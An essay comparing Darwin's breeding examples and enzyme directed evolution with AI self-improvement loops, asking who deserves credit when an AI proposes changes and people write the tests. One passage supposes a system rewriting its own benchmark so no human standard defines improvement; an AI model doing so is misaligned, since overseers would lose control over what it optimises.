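# Artificial and natural selection as an analogy for AI self-improvement guided by people

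## What breeding, evolution and AI self-improvement loops share

Artificial selection means changing a kind of animal or plant by choosing which individuals breed. Pigeon fanciers, cattle farmers and seed growers all do this, and most of the differences they choose among arise without their help. Chemists do something similar with proteins. In directed evolution, they mutate a gene, test the proteins that the mutant genes produce, and repeat the process with the best ones.

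Some AI systems now improve in a similar way. A program produces variants of an AI agent (a language model that works in a loop with tools and a memory). It runs each variant through a test that people wrote and keeps the ones that do well as starting points for further changes. Breeders take credit for a breed even though the variation in it arose naturally. If choosing is enough to earn that credit, the people who write the tests for AI systems may deserve similar credit for improvements that an AI proposed.

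### Three conditions for evolution by selection

In *The Units of Selection* (1970), the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin reduced Darwin's theory to three conditions. Individuals in a population differ from one another (variation). Different kinds of individual survive and reproduce at different rates, so they differ in fitness, the number of descendants an individual leaves. Parents that contribute more to later generations tend to have offspring that also contribute more (heredity). The population changes as long as all three conditions hold.

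The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith points out in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* (2007) that the third condition is slightly stronger than necessary. Suppose that tall individuals leave more offspring than short ones in one generation, and that height runs in families. The next generation will be taller even if height makes no difference to reproduction from then on. Lewontin's later wording requires only that offspring inherit the trait, not the advantage it once gave. Similarly, a change that raised an AI agent's score on last month's test stays in its descendants' code after somebody has replaced the test.

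Selection does not require anyone to choose. Lewontin's plainest case is two bacterial strains that divide at different rates in more broth than they can use, so they do not compete for food. Godfrey-Smith works through the arithmetic of a similar case, in which every individual splits into exactly two, type A after one day and type B after two. Type A therefore doubles each day, while type B grows by a factor of √2, about 1.41. If they start in equal numbers, A outnumbers B by 32 to 1 after ten days. A simple count of offspring per parent would show no difference in fitness, because the types differ only in how soon they divide.

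The gaps in these conditions matter more to the question of credit than the conditions themselves. Lewontin doesn't specify how traits are inherited, so copying a computer file counts as much as passing on DNA. He also doesn't specify why some variants do better than others. Godfrey-Smith adds that variation need not be random. It can even be "directed", meaning more likely to arise because it is likely to help, although selection may then explain less of the result. The conditions also don't separate natural from artificial selection, a distinction that Godfrey-Smith thinks has no theoretical importance within biology. A flask of bacteria, a pigeon loft and a collection of AI agents can all meet the conditions, but meeting them doesn't establish where the variants came from or who, if anyone, selected among them.

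In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich treat the conditions as a minimum that a process can meet to varying degrees. They think it is unclear whether variation among AI systems will come mostly from copying errors or from deliberate changes by designers. In a self-improvement loop, variation usually comes from a third source, a language model that writes the changes.

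### Darwin's three kinds of selection

In *Selection by Man*, a chapter of his 1868 work on domesticated animals and plants, Charles Darwin distinguished three kinds of selection according to who chooses and what the chooser has in mind.

Methodical selection is breeding towards a standard fixed in advance. For example, a pigeon breeder who wants birds with pure white heads breeds each year only from those that come closest.

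Unconscious selection happens when people keep the animals they value most and get rid of the rest, without intending to alter the breed. Darwin's example in *The Origin of Species by means of Natural Selection* is a man who keeps pointers, gets the best dogs he can and breeds from the best of his own. He only wants good dogs, but over enough generations he and others like him change the breed.

Natural selection happens without a person choosing. The individuals best suited to their conditions tend to survive and reproduce, as when a hard frost kills the tender seedlings in a garden and spares the hardy ones. It also acts on domesticated plants and animals, sometimes against the owner's wishes. For example, the frost may well kill the seedling whose flowers the gardener liked best.

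Darwin thought that unconscious selection shades into methodical selection and that only the extreme cases can be clearly distinguished. AI development has examples near both extremes. A research team that writes a benchmark (a fixed set of scored tasks) and keeps whichever agent scores highest is selecting methodically. A programmer who tries two coding assistants and cancels the worse one has no plan for the future of coding assistants, but the choice still helps one product line continue and another die out.

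### One turn of a self-improvement loop

*A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) describes a closed loop in which a system proposes a change, evaluates it, and keeps it if it succeeds. The modified system then takes part in the next cycle. Suppose, for example, that the system is a coding agent that solves 40 out of 100 programming problems.

The self-improvement loop begins by picking a parent from an archive of earlier variants. The parent need not be the best variant, since a mediocre one may lead to improvements that the current best does not. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a self-modifying coding agent, keeps a varied archive so that several lines of descent can continue at once.

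Next, a language model proposes a change. It might read the records of the parent's failed attempts and rewrite part of the parent's harness. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) defines the harness as everything around the model that turns it into an agent: instructions, tools, memory and the code that ties them together. For example, if the parent submitted programs that did not run, the model might add a step that runs each program before submission.

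An evaluator then tests the child. An evaluator is anything that gives a signal of a candidate's quality, such as automatic tests, a proof checker, another language model acting as judge, or a person. Here the evaluator is the same set of 100 problems, and the child solves 46.

Finally, the loop compares the scores and keeps or drops the child according to a rule. If kept, the child enters the archive and may become a parent in a later cycle. Its fitness is the number of times the loop uses it as a parent. All of Lewontin's conditions hold: the archive contains different agents, the loop uses some as parents more often than others, and each child starts as a copy of its parent's code.

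Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *What Improves, Who Drives It*, compress the cycle into a single line:

Xₖ₊₁ = Iₖ(Xₖ; Φₖ)

X is the thing being improved, k is the version number, and Φ is the feedback on that version. I stands for the "improver", the mechanism that proposes, evaluates, selects and applies changes. Grouping these functions is convenient for an engineer but makes it harder to assign credit, because breeding separates proposing from selecting. The table lists those two jobs separately and adds two more that are easy to overlook: deciding what counts as better and paying for the process.

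| Role | Pigeon loft | Enzyme laboratory | AI self-improvement loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generator (produces the variants) | Mutation, and the mixing of genes at mating | Random mutations that the chemist introduces into a gene | A language model, often the agent's own |
| Selector (decides which variants reproduce) | The fancier | The chemist, going by the results of a screen (a test that scores many proteins) | A program that applies a rule to test scores |
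| Author of the selection criterion | The fancier, or the club that sets the show standard | The chemist who designs the screen | The people who wrote the benchmark and the rule |
| Supplier of resources | The fancier, with feed, space and years of time | The laboratory and its funders | The company or laboratory that pays for the computing |

In pigeon breeding, one person can fill every role except generator, and the breeder has some influence even over that role by choosing which birds to pair. The chemist has more influence because they cause the mutations, though they don't know which ones will help. In the AI loop, by contrast, software selects by a standard that people gave it. The agent under selection may also be the generator, which has no counterpart in pigeon breeding.

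### What the "self" refers to

*From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (2026) defines recursive self-improvement as a process in which an AI system helps modify itself, keeps the changes, and uses the revised system both for its tasks and for further improvement. Many researchers use a stricter definition, in which a gain in one cycle must also make the system better at improving itself in later cycles.

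The stricter sense matters because a loop can produce better and better agents while its way of improving them stays unchanged. Similarly, a breeder whose birds win more prizes every year has better birds, but may not have become better at breeding. To find out, one would have to give the same person, once as a novice and once as a veteran, the same flock and the same number of seasons, which is impossible. Software can be tested this way, by applying the earlier and later improvers to the same starting system, on the same budget, and comparing the successors they produce. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) call this a swap test in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*. They read 26 studies that claimed a better improver and found that 4 had made this comparison. For most such claims, then, the published evidence does not isolate what the later improver contributed.

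Another difficulty is deciding what the "self" in "recursive self-improvement" is, a question Salvaggio raised in November 2026 in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*. He discusses Chen, Wang and Qu's remark that every improvement loop relies on the claim that some signal can stand in for human judgement. The quality of the improvement then depends on the signal used for each task, and what a system can do depends partly on what one counts as part of it.

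Most loops fall short of self-improvement if the "self" is only the language model, because the test, the rule and the computing all come from outside it. The term is accurate if the self includes the whole company and its engineers, but it then describes something unremarkable, like a workshop improving itself by building a better lathe.

Whether "self-improvement" is the right term depends partly on how much of the work people do. If an engineer reads every change an AI proposes and accepts one in ten, the AI generates the variants and the engineer selects among them, as a breeder would. If the engineer instead writes a benchmark and leaves the loop alone for a month, software does the day-to-day selecting, but still by the engineer's standard. If the system then rewrites the benchmark, a human standard no longer determines what counts as an improvement.

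*Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) defines "self" to allow outside components such as teacher models and automatic checkers, provided that the loop runs without continuous human supervision once people have started it. This definition is workable for engineers but flawed as a guide to credit, because it depends only on who is present while the loop runs. A chemist who spends a year designing a screen still deserves credit for the experiment if a robot carries it out.

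*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes recursive improvement as something that can involve a system of AI agents, people, automated evaluators and computers, rather than only one AI rewriting itself. Anyone who calls such a system autonomous therefore has to specify how much of the work people do and at which stages. The stages matter because a person who contributes one per cent of the hours may spend them deciding what counts as better.

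The share of the work done by people has also changed. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes this change at the company, which makes the Claude models. Until 2023 people wrote the code. From 2023 to 2025 they copied short snippets from chatbots, and after that coding agents began to write and edit code on their own, sometimes entire files. A contributor to the forum discussion *What do people mean by “recursive self-improvement”?* calls recursive self-improvement "more of a continuum" and reports that some people see an early, partial form of it in Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, writing most of the code used to improve Claude Code.

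### Two senses of credit

"Credit" here can mean causal credit or authorship credit, and people easily confuse the two when they argue about AI. Causal credit is how much worse the result would have been without a given contribution. Authorship credit concerns who may claim the result as their work, by the standards of ethics, science or law.

Breeding a variety is different from being necessary for its existence. A pigeon fancier's birds might starve without the only grain merchant for miles, but nobody thinks the merchant bred them. If two fanciers independently produce the same new variety in the same spring, the variety would still exist if only one of them had produced it, but each can rightly claim to have bred their own birds.

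Two figures that Salvaggio cites show how the senses can be hard to tell apart for AI. In May 2026 Anthropic said that Claude had written 80% of the code merged into the company's shared codebase. In November METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published a report that Anthropic had commissioned. METR estimated that the company's benchmark scores had risen as much in one year as they previously would have in two, and it attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. It attached "substantial uncertainty" to the estimate, and Anthropic redacted the evidence that METR had found most useful.

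The numbers match, but they measure different things. The share of code measures who wrote the lines. That is relevant to authorship but doesn't settle it, since a typist produces every word of a dictated novel. METR's figure estimates causal credit, but only for the speed-up. If one year brought two years' worth of progress, the speed-up is the extra year's worth, and 80% of that is 40% of the year's total. Neither figure measures who decided what the code was for.

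## Darwin's breeders and the case for crediting the selector

On one view, the people who decide what an AI system's code is for deserve the credit for its improvement, whoever or whatever proposes the changes. The best case for this view comes from animal breeding, and Charles Darwin made it in *The Variation of Animals and Plants under Domestication* (1868), where he called selection "the paramount power" behind domestic breeds.

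### Adding up small differences

Darwin began *The Origin of Species* (1859) with farms and gardens rather than wild nature. He summed up his account of breeding in the first chapter: "nature gives successive variations; man adds them up". Breeders cannot produce a longer beak directly, so they have to wait for a bird with a slightly longer one to hatch, breed from it and wait again.

Darwin's main example was the domestic pigeon. He kept every breed he could get and joined two London pigeon clubs. A short-faced tumbler has a beak like a finch's. A pouter can inflate its huge crop, the pouch in a bird's throat where it stores food. A fantail has thirty or even forty tail feathers, instead of the twelve or fourteen normal for the pigeon family. He thought that an ornithologist who took such birds for wild ones would sort them into at least twenty species.

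Darwin nevertheless concluded that the domestic pigeon breeds all descend from one wild species, the rock pigeon. Part of his evidence came from crossing two breeds, white fantails and black barbs, and then mating their mottled offspring with one another. One grandchild had the blue body, white rump and black wing bars of a wild rock pigeon, although all its grandparents were plain white or plain black.

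If the fantail's ancestors had ordinary tails, the extra feathers must have accumulated under domestication. Darwin guessed that the parent of all fantails had only fourteen tail feathers, spread a little wider than usual. As an invented example of what the breeder adds, suppose that one chick in a hundred hatches with two more tail feathers than its parents and passes them on. Getting from fourteen feathers to thirty takes eight such steps. The chance that all eight occur together in one chick is 1 in 100⁸, or 1 in 10¹⁶, so no fancier would ever see it. A fancier who breeds from the improved bird each time needs to hatch about a hundred chicks per step, or about 800 in all. The mutations are equally rare in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the fancier choosing the improved bird at each step.

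Darwin also had evidence that the direction of change follows the breeder's choices. Cabbage varieties differ greatly in their leaves, which people eat, and hardly at all in their flowers. In the heartsease, a kind of pansy, the flowers differ and the leaves are alike. Every part of both plants varies to some extent, so variation alone would not predict this pattern, but growers' preferences do.

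Darwin's strawberry example comes close to a before-and-after comparison of the effect of selection. He wrote that strawberries had always varied, but gardeners had ignored the slight differences. He was answering a remark that it was lucky strawberries began to vary just when gardeners began to pay attention to them. Once gardeners picked out plants with larger, earlier or better fruit and bred from the best seedlings, many excellent varieties appeared within thirty or forty years. The comparison isn't clean, because gardeners also crossed strawberries with other species, which gave them more variation to choose from.

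Choosing which animals to breed also takes skill. In Saxony, people selected merino sheep as a trade. They put each sheep on a table and studied it three times, months apart, before deciding which should breed. Darwin thought that not one person in a thousand had the eye and judgement to become an eminent breeder, and said he had tried and failed to see some of the differences that breeders act on. The grain merchant who keeps a fancier's birds alive is also a cause of the result but needs no such skill, which is one reason to call only the fancier an author.

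The case for crediting the selector is weaker when a variation arrives almost complete. Darwin believed that the ancon sheep, a short-legged breed, had appeared in a single step. If an animal is born with a striking trait that it passes on reliably, the breeder has only one easy decision to make, which is to keep the animal and prevent unwanted crosses. The selector has the best claim to credit when improvements are small, numerous and hard to spot. Similarly, an engineer who accepts one large, finished improvement from a language model has done less selecting than one who reaches the same result by choosing fifty small ones.

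### The architect and the fallen stones

Darwin ends his discussion of breeders in the 1868 book with an argument about who deserves admiration. He asks the reader to imagine an architect who must build with uncut stones fallen from a cliff.

Gravity, the type of rock and the slope of the cliff determined each stone's shape, and these causes have nothing to do with the building. The architect picks wedge-shaped stones from the heap for the arches and long ones for the lintels (the beams over doors and windows), and ends up with a fine building. Darwin concluded that we would admire the architect's skill more than if the stones had come ready-shaped. He thought the same of animals and plants. Selection can do nothing without variations, and variations have causes of their own, but he considered variations far less important than selection in a complex and well-adapted organism.

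The argument for crediting the architect assumes that the stones' shapes are unrelated to their use. The building stands because each stone suits its place. If the cliff did nothing to produce that fit, all of it came from the architect's choices. The biological equivalent is blind variation, meaning variation whose chance of arising does not depend on whether it would help.

Darwin's first version of the example lacked this premise. In a letter to the botanist Joseph Hooker in June 1860, he gave his architect squared stones, bricks and timber, and observed that people who admire a building speak of the architect and not of the brick-maker. Those materials spoil the argument, because a brick-maker makes bricks for building and so is partly responsible for how well they fit in a wall. By 1863 Darwin had replaced the bricks with stones from a cliff, which have no maker to share the credit.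 The new version also suited his disagreement with the botanist Asa Gray, who believed that variation had been led along beneficial lines.

The premise makes a large difference to how much sorting the architect does. Suppose that one fallen stone in a hundred is a usable wedge. An architect who needs twenty wedges then has to look through about 2,000 stones. If a quarry owner who has seen the plans instead sends a load in which half the stones are usable wedges, the architect has to look through only about forty. The arch is the same, but the architect has done a fiftieth of the sorting because the quarry owner knew the plans.

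Darwin's argument therefore supports giving the selector nearly all the credit only when variation is blind. The selector deserves less when the variants already suit their purpose before anyone chooses among them. Mutations in pigeons are blind, but a language model's proposals may not be if the model has read the records of an agent's failures and written a change to fix them.

Pigeon breeders influence the supply of variants, even though they can't direct any single mutation, because next year's chicks vary around the birds they kept. This gives them a stronger claim to credit than someone choosing among fallen stones, whose choice has no effect on which stones fall next. Darwin quotes a successful wheat grower, Mr Sheriff, who regarded a good variety as the forerunner of a better one.

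Darwin returned to the architect at the end of the book to answer critics who thought selection explains nothing unless the cause of each variation is known. He replied that someone who understands how the building went up, and why the arches needed wedge-shaped stones, cannot fairly complain of learning nothing just because no one knows how each stone got its shape. This reply relies on the same premise, that the stones were not cut to plan. If a mason had cut them that way, an account that left out the mason would leave out part of the reason why they fit.

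### A proportion between breeders and nature

Darwin compared breeders with nature to show that natural selection could produce new species. White, Hodge and Radick (2021), in *Darwin's Argument by Analogy*, read the comparison as a proportion, a form of reasoning that goes back to Greek mathematics. A proportion has four terms, as in "10 is to 5 as 2 is to 1". It compares two relations, so the things on either side can be quite different. For example, gloves are to hands as socks are to feet, although hands are not much like feet.

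On this reading the argument has two stages. Darwin first argued that the struggle for existence can produce varieties in the wild, just as breeders produce domestic ones. This struggle is the competition that follows when more individuals are born than can survive. Like a breeder, it favours some inherited differences over others, generation after generation.

The second stage moves from a weaker selector to a stronger one. It uses a rule that holds for numerical proportions, that the middle terms can change places. If 10 is to 5 as 2 is to 1, then 10 is to 2 as 5 is to 1. Applied to selection, the rule gives:

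natural selection : its effects = artificial selection : its effects

therefore

natural selection : artificial selection = effects of natural selection : effects of artificial selection

The struggle for existence selects on smaller differences than any breeder does, acts on more traits and has gone on for far longer. If it is a much stronger cause of the same kind, it should have much larger effects. Darwin therefore inferred that it could produce new species, where breeders had produced only new varieties.

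The analogy helped Darwin show that natural selection was powerful enough. He did not need it to show that natural selection exists, which he inferred separately from the fact that organisms vary and produce more offspring than can survive. White and colleagues also reject the popular story that Darwin got the idea of natural selection from breeders. For months in 1838 he treated selective breeding as an unnatural art with no counterpart in the wild, and changed his mind only near the end of that year.

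They consider an argument of this kind valid if the same relation holds in both cases and has the same consequences. The same test applies to a modern extension of Darwin's proportion, in which the author of a benchmark is to an AI agent as the fancier is to the fantail. The extension can pass even though a benchmark looks nothing like a pigeon show, as long as choosing among an AI's proposals has the same effect as choosing among chicks. That depends largely on how blind the proposals are.

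### The objection that breeders had never made a species

Many of Darwin's contemporaries thought the analogy counted against him. They reasoned that breeders, working carefully and with clear aims, had produced only varieties, so nature should produce only varieties too if it worked the same way. Even Darwin's allies Charles Lyell and Alfred Russel Wallace pressed him to drop the analogy. Gibson (2025), in *Conceptual Revision*, argues that the analogy could support Darwin's theory only if readers first gave up three common beliefs, two about breeding and one about the history of the Earth.

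Many naturalists believed that selection required a breeder's strict control over mating. The geologist Adam Sedgwick objected that domestic varieties were products of "human design" and could not exist in nature. The naturalist Moritz Wagner argued that free crossing destroys a new variety unless geography isolates it, much as a breeder would. Darwin answered both with unconscious selection, which required only that some individuals leave more offspring than others. He wrote that English racehorses had improved because people kept breeding from the fastest, without separating them from the rest.

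Naturalists also believed that variation had fixed limits. The Swiss naturalist François Jules Pictet accepted that breeders modify animals a great deal, but he knew of no case of them changing the essential nature of an organ, let alone turning gills into lungs. Darwin thought Pictet's review entirely fair. He answered that the limits came from the breeders, who are capricious, work for short periods and mostly notice only external traits.

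Finally, Darwin needed far more time than most people thought the Earth had existed. He relied on Lyell's view that the Earth is immensely old and changes gradually, and estimated that the Weald, a lowland area of England, had alone taken 300 million years to form. The physicist William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, calculated that only about 98 million years had passed since the Earth's crust solidified, and at most 400 million. The Earth is about 4.5 billion years old, so we can infer little about what selection can do from a few thousand years of breeding.

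As Gibson notes, these arguments often failed to persuade people at the time, and modern biology qualifies two of them. A population can split into two species without either half reproducing more successfully than the other, and genetic constraints do rule out some changes.

Darwin's reply about control also weakens the case for calling the breeder an author. Anyone making that case would want to keep the "human design" that Sedgwick insisted on. Darwin rescued the analogy by arguing that selection works without design, and that deliberate breeding is a feeble version of a process that happens without deliberation. The more convincing this argument is as biology, the less the breeder's purpose seems to matter to the result.

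### Selection without a plan

Unconscious selection is a useful test because the breeder influences the breed without intending to change it. Darwin took one example from the agricultural writer William Youatt. Two farmers, Mr Buckley and Mr Burgess, kept flocks of Leicester sheep descended purely from the stock of the breeder Robert Bakewell. After more than fifty years, the flocks looked like different varieties, although neither owner had wanted or expected this.

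The owners' everyday decisions about which sheep to keep probably explain much of the difference. Chance may explain some of it, since small, closed flocks can drift apart without selection. Buckley has causal credit for his flock to the extent that his choices shaped it, because different choices would have produced different sheep. But it would be odd to call him the author of a variety he didn't know he was making.

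The history of the pear shows a further difference between the two kinds of credit. Gardeners in classical times grew the best pear they could find, sowed its seeds and kept any seedling that turned out slightly better. Darwin inferred from the Roman writer Pliny's description that their pears were very poor. He wrote that we owe our excellent fruit to these gardeners "in some small degree", which is about right for each of them individually. Together, growers over two thousand years improved the pear enormously, but it would be much the same today if any one of them had never grown pears, and none of the early growers had the modern fruit in mind.

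Someone who wants to credit the selector can reply that each gardener intended to grow a better pear than the last one, and some succeeded. The gardeners might then deserve credit for individual steps even if nobody deserves credit for the whole. This seems right, and it applies to the fantail too. Darwin thought it mostly incorrect to speak of anyone as trying to make a fantail, since whoever first chose a pigeon with a slightly larger tail had no idea what its descendants would look like. Later fanciers with a show standard could aim for a fantail. They have a stronger claim to credit than the first fancier did, because they could foresee more of the result when they chose.

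Customers who drop the worse of two coding assistants are much like the pear growers, and nobody would call them inventors. A team that selects by its own benchmark is more like the later fanciers, as long as the benchmark describes what the team wants.

Breeders may have changed their animals most when they weren't trying to change the breed, in which case they deserve credit for causing those changes but less credit for designing them. *The concepts of “domestication” and “artificial selection” and their significance* (Alvarez Tostado Reyes, Juárez-Barrera and Bueno-Hernández, 2026) suggests that unconscious selection probably had more power to change breeds than methodical selection, because it did not focus on a particular goal. People who kept an animal for one trait also preserved others that they weren't thinking about.

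### Artificial selection as a kind of natural selection

Alvarez Tostado Reyes and colleagues treat natural and artificial selection as parts of a continuum, with unconscious selection as a bridge between deliberate breeding and nature. The philosopher of biology Robert Brandon makes the stronger claim that artificial selection is a kind of natural selection. People are part of a domestic animal's environment. A sheep that pleases its owner leaves more offspring because it suits its surroundings, as does a grouse whose colour hides it from hawks.

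Two of Darwin's examples fit Brandon's claim well. In parts of Europe, people warned against keeping white pigeons because hawks caught so many of them. Shepherds with white flocks destroyed every lamb that showed a trace of black. Both the hawks and the shepherds left fewer animals of one colour to breed. A biologist who knew only which animals had survived and bred could not tell which case was artificial selection.

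If Brandon is right, artificial selection is natural selection in which people do the choosing, not a separate kind of cause. This is a problem for any argument that credits a selector as an author for selecting alone. By that argument, the hawk would be an author of darker pigeons, and the struggle for existence would deserve more credit as an author than any breeder.

A shepherd, unlike a hawk, has a standard for the flock. The shepherd can explain why black lambs are unwanted, can decide to keep them next year, and can be held responsible for what the flock becomes. In an AI self-improvement loop, the program that compares scores and discards the lower-scoring candidates selects only as the hawk does. If anyone deserves authorship credit for the selection, it is the people who decided what the scores should measure.

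## Directed evolution of enzymes, where people write the test

Chemists who breed proteins have to decide what to measure and build a test for it before they can select anything, because they can't see which enzyme works better the way a pigeon fancier can see which bird has the wider tail. In her Nobel lecture, *Innovation by Evolution* (2018), the chemist and engineer Frances Arnold writes that she often explains her work as "molecular breeding", a term she took from Pim Stemmer, another pioneer of directed evolution.

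Directed evolution resembles an AI self-improvement loop more closely than pigeon breeding does, because people write the test before the variants exist. In early experiments chance produced the variants, but in some laboratories a machine-learning model now proposes them, which makes it harder to argue that the selector deserves the credit.

### One round, step by step

An enzyme is a protein that speeds up a chemical reaction. A protein is a chain of amino acids, which come in 20 standard kinds. A gene sets their order, and a mutation in the gene can swap one amino acid for another, which chemists call a substitution.

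The chemist starts with an enzyme that already does the desired job a little, and copies its gene with a method that makes occasional mistakes. The chemist puts the faulty copies into bacteria, and each bacterium grows into a colony that makes its own version of the enzyme. The chemist then tests the colonies, takes the gene from the best one and repeats the process.

In *Tuning the activity of an enzyme for unusual environments*, Chen and Arnold (1993) applied directed evolution to subtilisin E, a bacterial enzyme that cuts up other proteins. *Directed evolution of enzymes at the crossroads of tradition and innovation*, a review, calls their experiment the first demonstration of the method for enzymes. They wanted subtilisin E to work in dimethylformamide (DMF), an organic solvent. Organic solvents dissolve many substances better than water does and allow some reactions that water prevents,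 but DMF destroys most of the natural enzyme's activity.

Chen and Arnold began with a variant that already had four substitutions. They had found these separately by random mutation and then combined them in one gene. *Enzyme Engineering for Nonaqueous Solvents* (1991) describes how they found two of them. They made the copying of the gene less accurate by adding manganese and unbalancing the supply of DNA's building blocks.

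Chen and Arnold screened the bacteria by growing them on plates containing casein, a milk protein. The bacteria secrete subtilisin, which digests the casein around a colony and leaves a clear halo. A filter carried the enzyme from each colony to a second casein plate that contained 35% DMF, so the solvent never touched the bacteria. They kept the colony whose enzyme left the largest halo on the second plate and used its gene for the next round.

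They ran three rounds and screened about 4,000 colonies in all. The winning line picked up 16 changes to its DNA, six of which altered the protein. The final enzyme, with ten substitutions, was 256 times as efficient as natural subtilisin in 60% DMF. It was about a third as efficient there as natural subtilisin is in plain water.

Most of that gain came before the three rounds began. In 40% DMF, the variant with four substitutions was already about 47 times as efficient as the natural enzyme, and the final variant was about 131 times as efficient, so the three rounds raised efficiency roughly threefold. Random mutation and screening had also found the first four substitutions, but the chemists chose to combine them in one gene.

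The halos also didn't show which mutations had helped. A chemist who picks a colony gets all its mutations, just as a breeder who chooses a pigeon for its tail also gets its other traits. When Chen and Arnold later tested each substitution alone, in 20% DMF, three of the six new ones made almost no difference to the enzyme's efficiency. All three had appeared in the first round, in the same gene as a substitution that clearly helped. They may have made the enzyme slightly more stable, or they may have been kept only because they were in the same gene as the helpful one.

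### Why nobody can test every variant

Subtilisin has 275 amino acids, according to the review *Production of subtilisin proteases in bacteria and yeast*. Each could be replaced by any of the 19 other kinds, which gives:

single substitutions: 275 × 19 = 5,225

double substitutions: (275 × 274 ÷ 2) × 19² = 13,600,675

Even if each of Chen and Arnold's 4,000 colonies had carried a different single substitution, they would have covered only about three quarters of the possible single substitutions. Testing every double substitution would have taken 3,400 experiments of the same size. There are about 23.5 billion triple substitutions, and about 3.5 × 10³⁰ ways to make ten substitutions.

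In practice they covered less, because copying errors usually change one DNA letter at a time, and a one-letter change can produce only some of the 19 alternative amino acids. They also mutated only part of the gene, the part that encodes the 49th amino acid onwards.

Working in steps makes the search possible, just as pigeon breeders can produce a fantail by selecting small changes over many generations. Arnold found the argument for proteins in a 1970 paper by the biologist John Maynard Smith. Most possible proteins do nothing useful, but evolution can still proceed if at least a few of the proteins that differ from a working one by a single amino acid also work. Arnold reasoned that some of these would also be slightly better at a new task. If each round doubled an enzyme's activity, eight rounds would multiply it by 256.

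The chemist's skill therefore goes into arranging the search, and the choice of starting enzyme matters most when the goal is new. In Arnold's words, "Directed evolution can innovate when the innovation is already present." For example, living things are not known to make bonds between carbon and silicon, but Arnold's group suspected that some iron-containing proteins could do it if chemists supplied the right synthetic ingredient. They found that a small electron-carrying protein from a microbe in an Icelandic hot pool could do it weakly. After three rounds of mutation and screening, the protein was 15 times as active as the catalysts chemists had invented for the reaction. Screening could improve this ability, but the chemists first had to guess that it might exist and look for it. According to *Machine Learning for Protein Engineering*, many projects fail at this stage.

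The mutation rate is a compromise. If it is too low, most of the colonies the chemist screens make the unchanged parent enzyme. A higher rate produces more variants, but more of them are broken. Suppose that each substitution has a one in three chance of ruining the enzyme. A copy with one substitution then works two times in three, but a copy with ten works less than 2% of the time.

Microbiologists often test enzymes by growing microbes in conditions where only those with a better enzyme survive. This can sort through millions of variants in one experiment, but it favours whatever helps the microbe. Arnold wanted enzymes for human uses, such as making a particular chemical in a solvent that no microbe lives in. She therefore used screens that limited her to a few thousand variants but measured what she cared about. The screens also had to be reproducible, because a good mutation might only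 double an enzyme's activity, and a test whose scores for the same enzyme varied from day to day would often lead her to pick the wrong parent.

The difficulty of the test matters too, and Chen and Arnold raised it as their enzyme improved. They ultimately wanted an enzyme for very high concentrations of DMF, but natural subtilisin is so weak above 20–30% that they could not have screened its variants there efficiently. They used 27% DMF to find the first mutations and 35% for the later rounds, and by the end the enzyme was good enough to test quickly at 60%.

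### Arnold's account of what the chemist contributes

Arnold says that fitness in directed evolution is "defined by the artificial selection I impose". In her laboratory, a protein is fit if it scores well on her screen, whether or not it would help an organism reproduce. What she calls the fundamental rule, "You get what you screen for", was her starting point in working out a strategy for enzymes.

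Arnold claims much less credit for the solutions. She says her starting enzymes are the products of billions of years of mutation and natural selection, and she calls being able to use them a gift from evolution. The mutations that adapted subtilisin to DMF surprised her group. They were on loops at the enzyme's surface, and the group could not explain how they worked, so it could not have planned them. Seven of the ten substitutions already existed in other natural subtilisins, although no natural subtilisin had more than three of them. Chen and Arnold described the result as a mix of amino acids from different natural enzymes.

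Arnold summarises the method as finding a starting enzyme, developing a test, and then repeating rounds of mutation and selection. It appealed to companies partly because they could improve an enzyme before they understood it. So on her account the chemist provides a goal, a starting point and a way to measure progress, but does not design the improved enzyme.

The chemist is in a similar position to Darwin's architect, because copying errors are blind variation, so this is a good case for crediting the selector. But the chemist has some control over the variation. Chen and Arnold chose which stretch of the gene to mutate, and in the silicon experiment Arnold's group aimed the mutations at the part of the protein where the reaction takes place. Within those regions, the mutations were still left to chance.

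### Models that propose the variants

Chance works less well when mutations interact. If the ten substitutions in Chen and Arnold's enzyme had acted independently, their effects would have multiplied to make it more than 800 times as efficient as the natural enzyme in 20% DMF. It was about 70 times as efficient. Biologists call such interactions epistasis. Epistasis can also make two changes help together when neither helps alone. A chemist who adds one mutation at a time may never find such a pair, and Chen and Arnold warned that following a single line of descent could lead to a dead end.

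Yang, Lal and colleagues (2025), including Arnold, worked on a problem of this kind in *Active learning-assisted directed evolution*. They wanted an enzyme that would build a ring of three carbon atoms. The reaction has two products, cis and trans, which have the same atoms in different arrangements. They wanted cis, but their starting enzyme made mostly trans. They chose five positions near the site of the reaction, which allow 20⁵, or 3.2 million, combinations of amino acids.

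The team first tried the ordinary approach, but no single substitution at the five positions helped much, and combining the best ones failed as well. They then made enzymes with random amino acids at all five positions and measured 216 variants. They trained a set of neural networks on the results to predict a variant's score from its five amino acids. The program ranked the possible combinations, favouring those with high predicted scores but also giving some weight to uncertainty, and the team made and tested the top 90. They added the new results to the training data and repeated the process with another 90.

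The share of starting material that became the desired product rose from 12% to 93%. The team tested 396 variants in this search, about 0.01% of the possibilities. None of the five amino acids in the best variant had looked like an obvious improvement when tested alone.

Nearly a third of the 90 variants that the model proposed in the first batch scored higher than the best of the 216 random ones. If the 90 had also been random, each would have had a 1 in 217 chance of beating all 216, and the expected number to do so would have been 0.4. The actual number was nearly 30, about 70 times as many, so the model's proposals were far from blind in the sense used for Darwin's architect.

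The comparison with ordinary directed evolution is less certain. Yang and colleagues did not run a full conventional campaign alongside their own, though they estimated that one would have taken about five rounds. They compared the methods in simulations, using two proteins for which other researchers had measured nearly all 160,000 variants at four positions. The model-guided search usually found better variants than random sampling or the average attempt to improve one position at a time. But it used 480 tests, while improving four positions one at a time takes only 76 (19 alternatives at each), so its advantage over that method is partly due to having more tests.

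The networks in this experiment began with no general information about proteins. They learned which combinations were promising from the chemists' measurements, so the screen influenced which combinations the networks proposed and was also used to test them.

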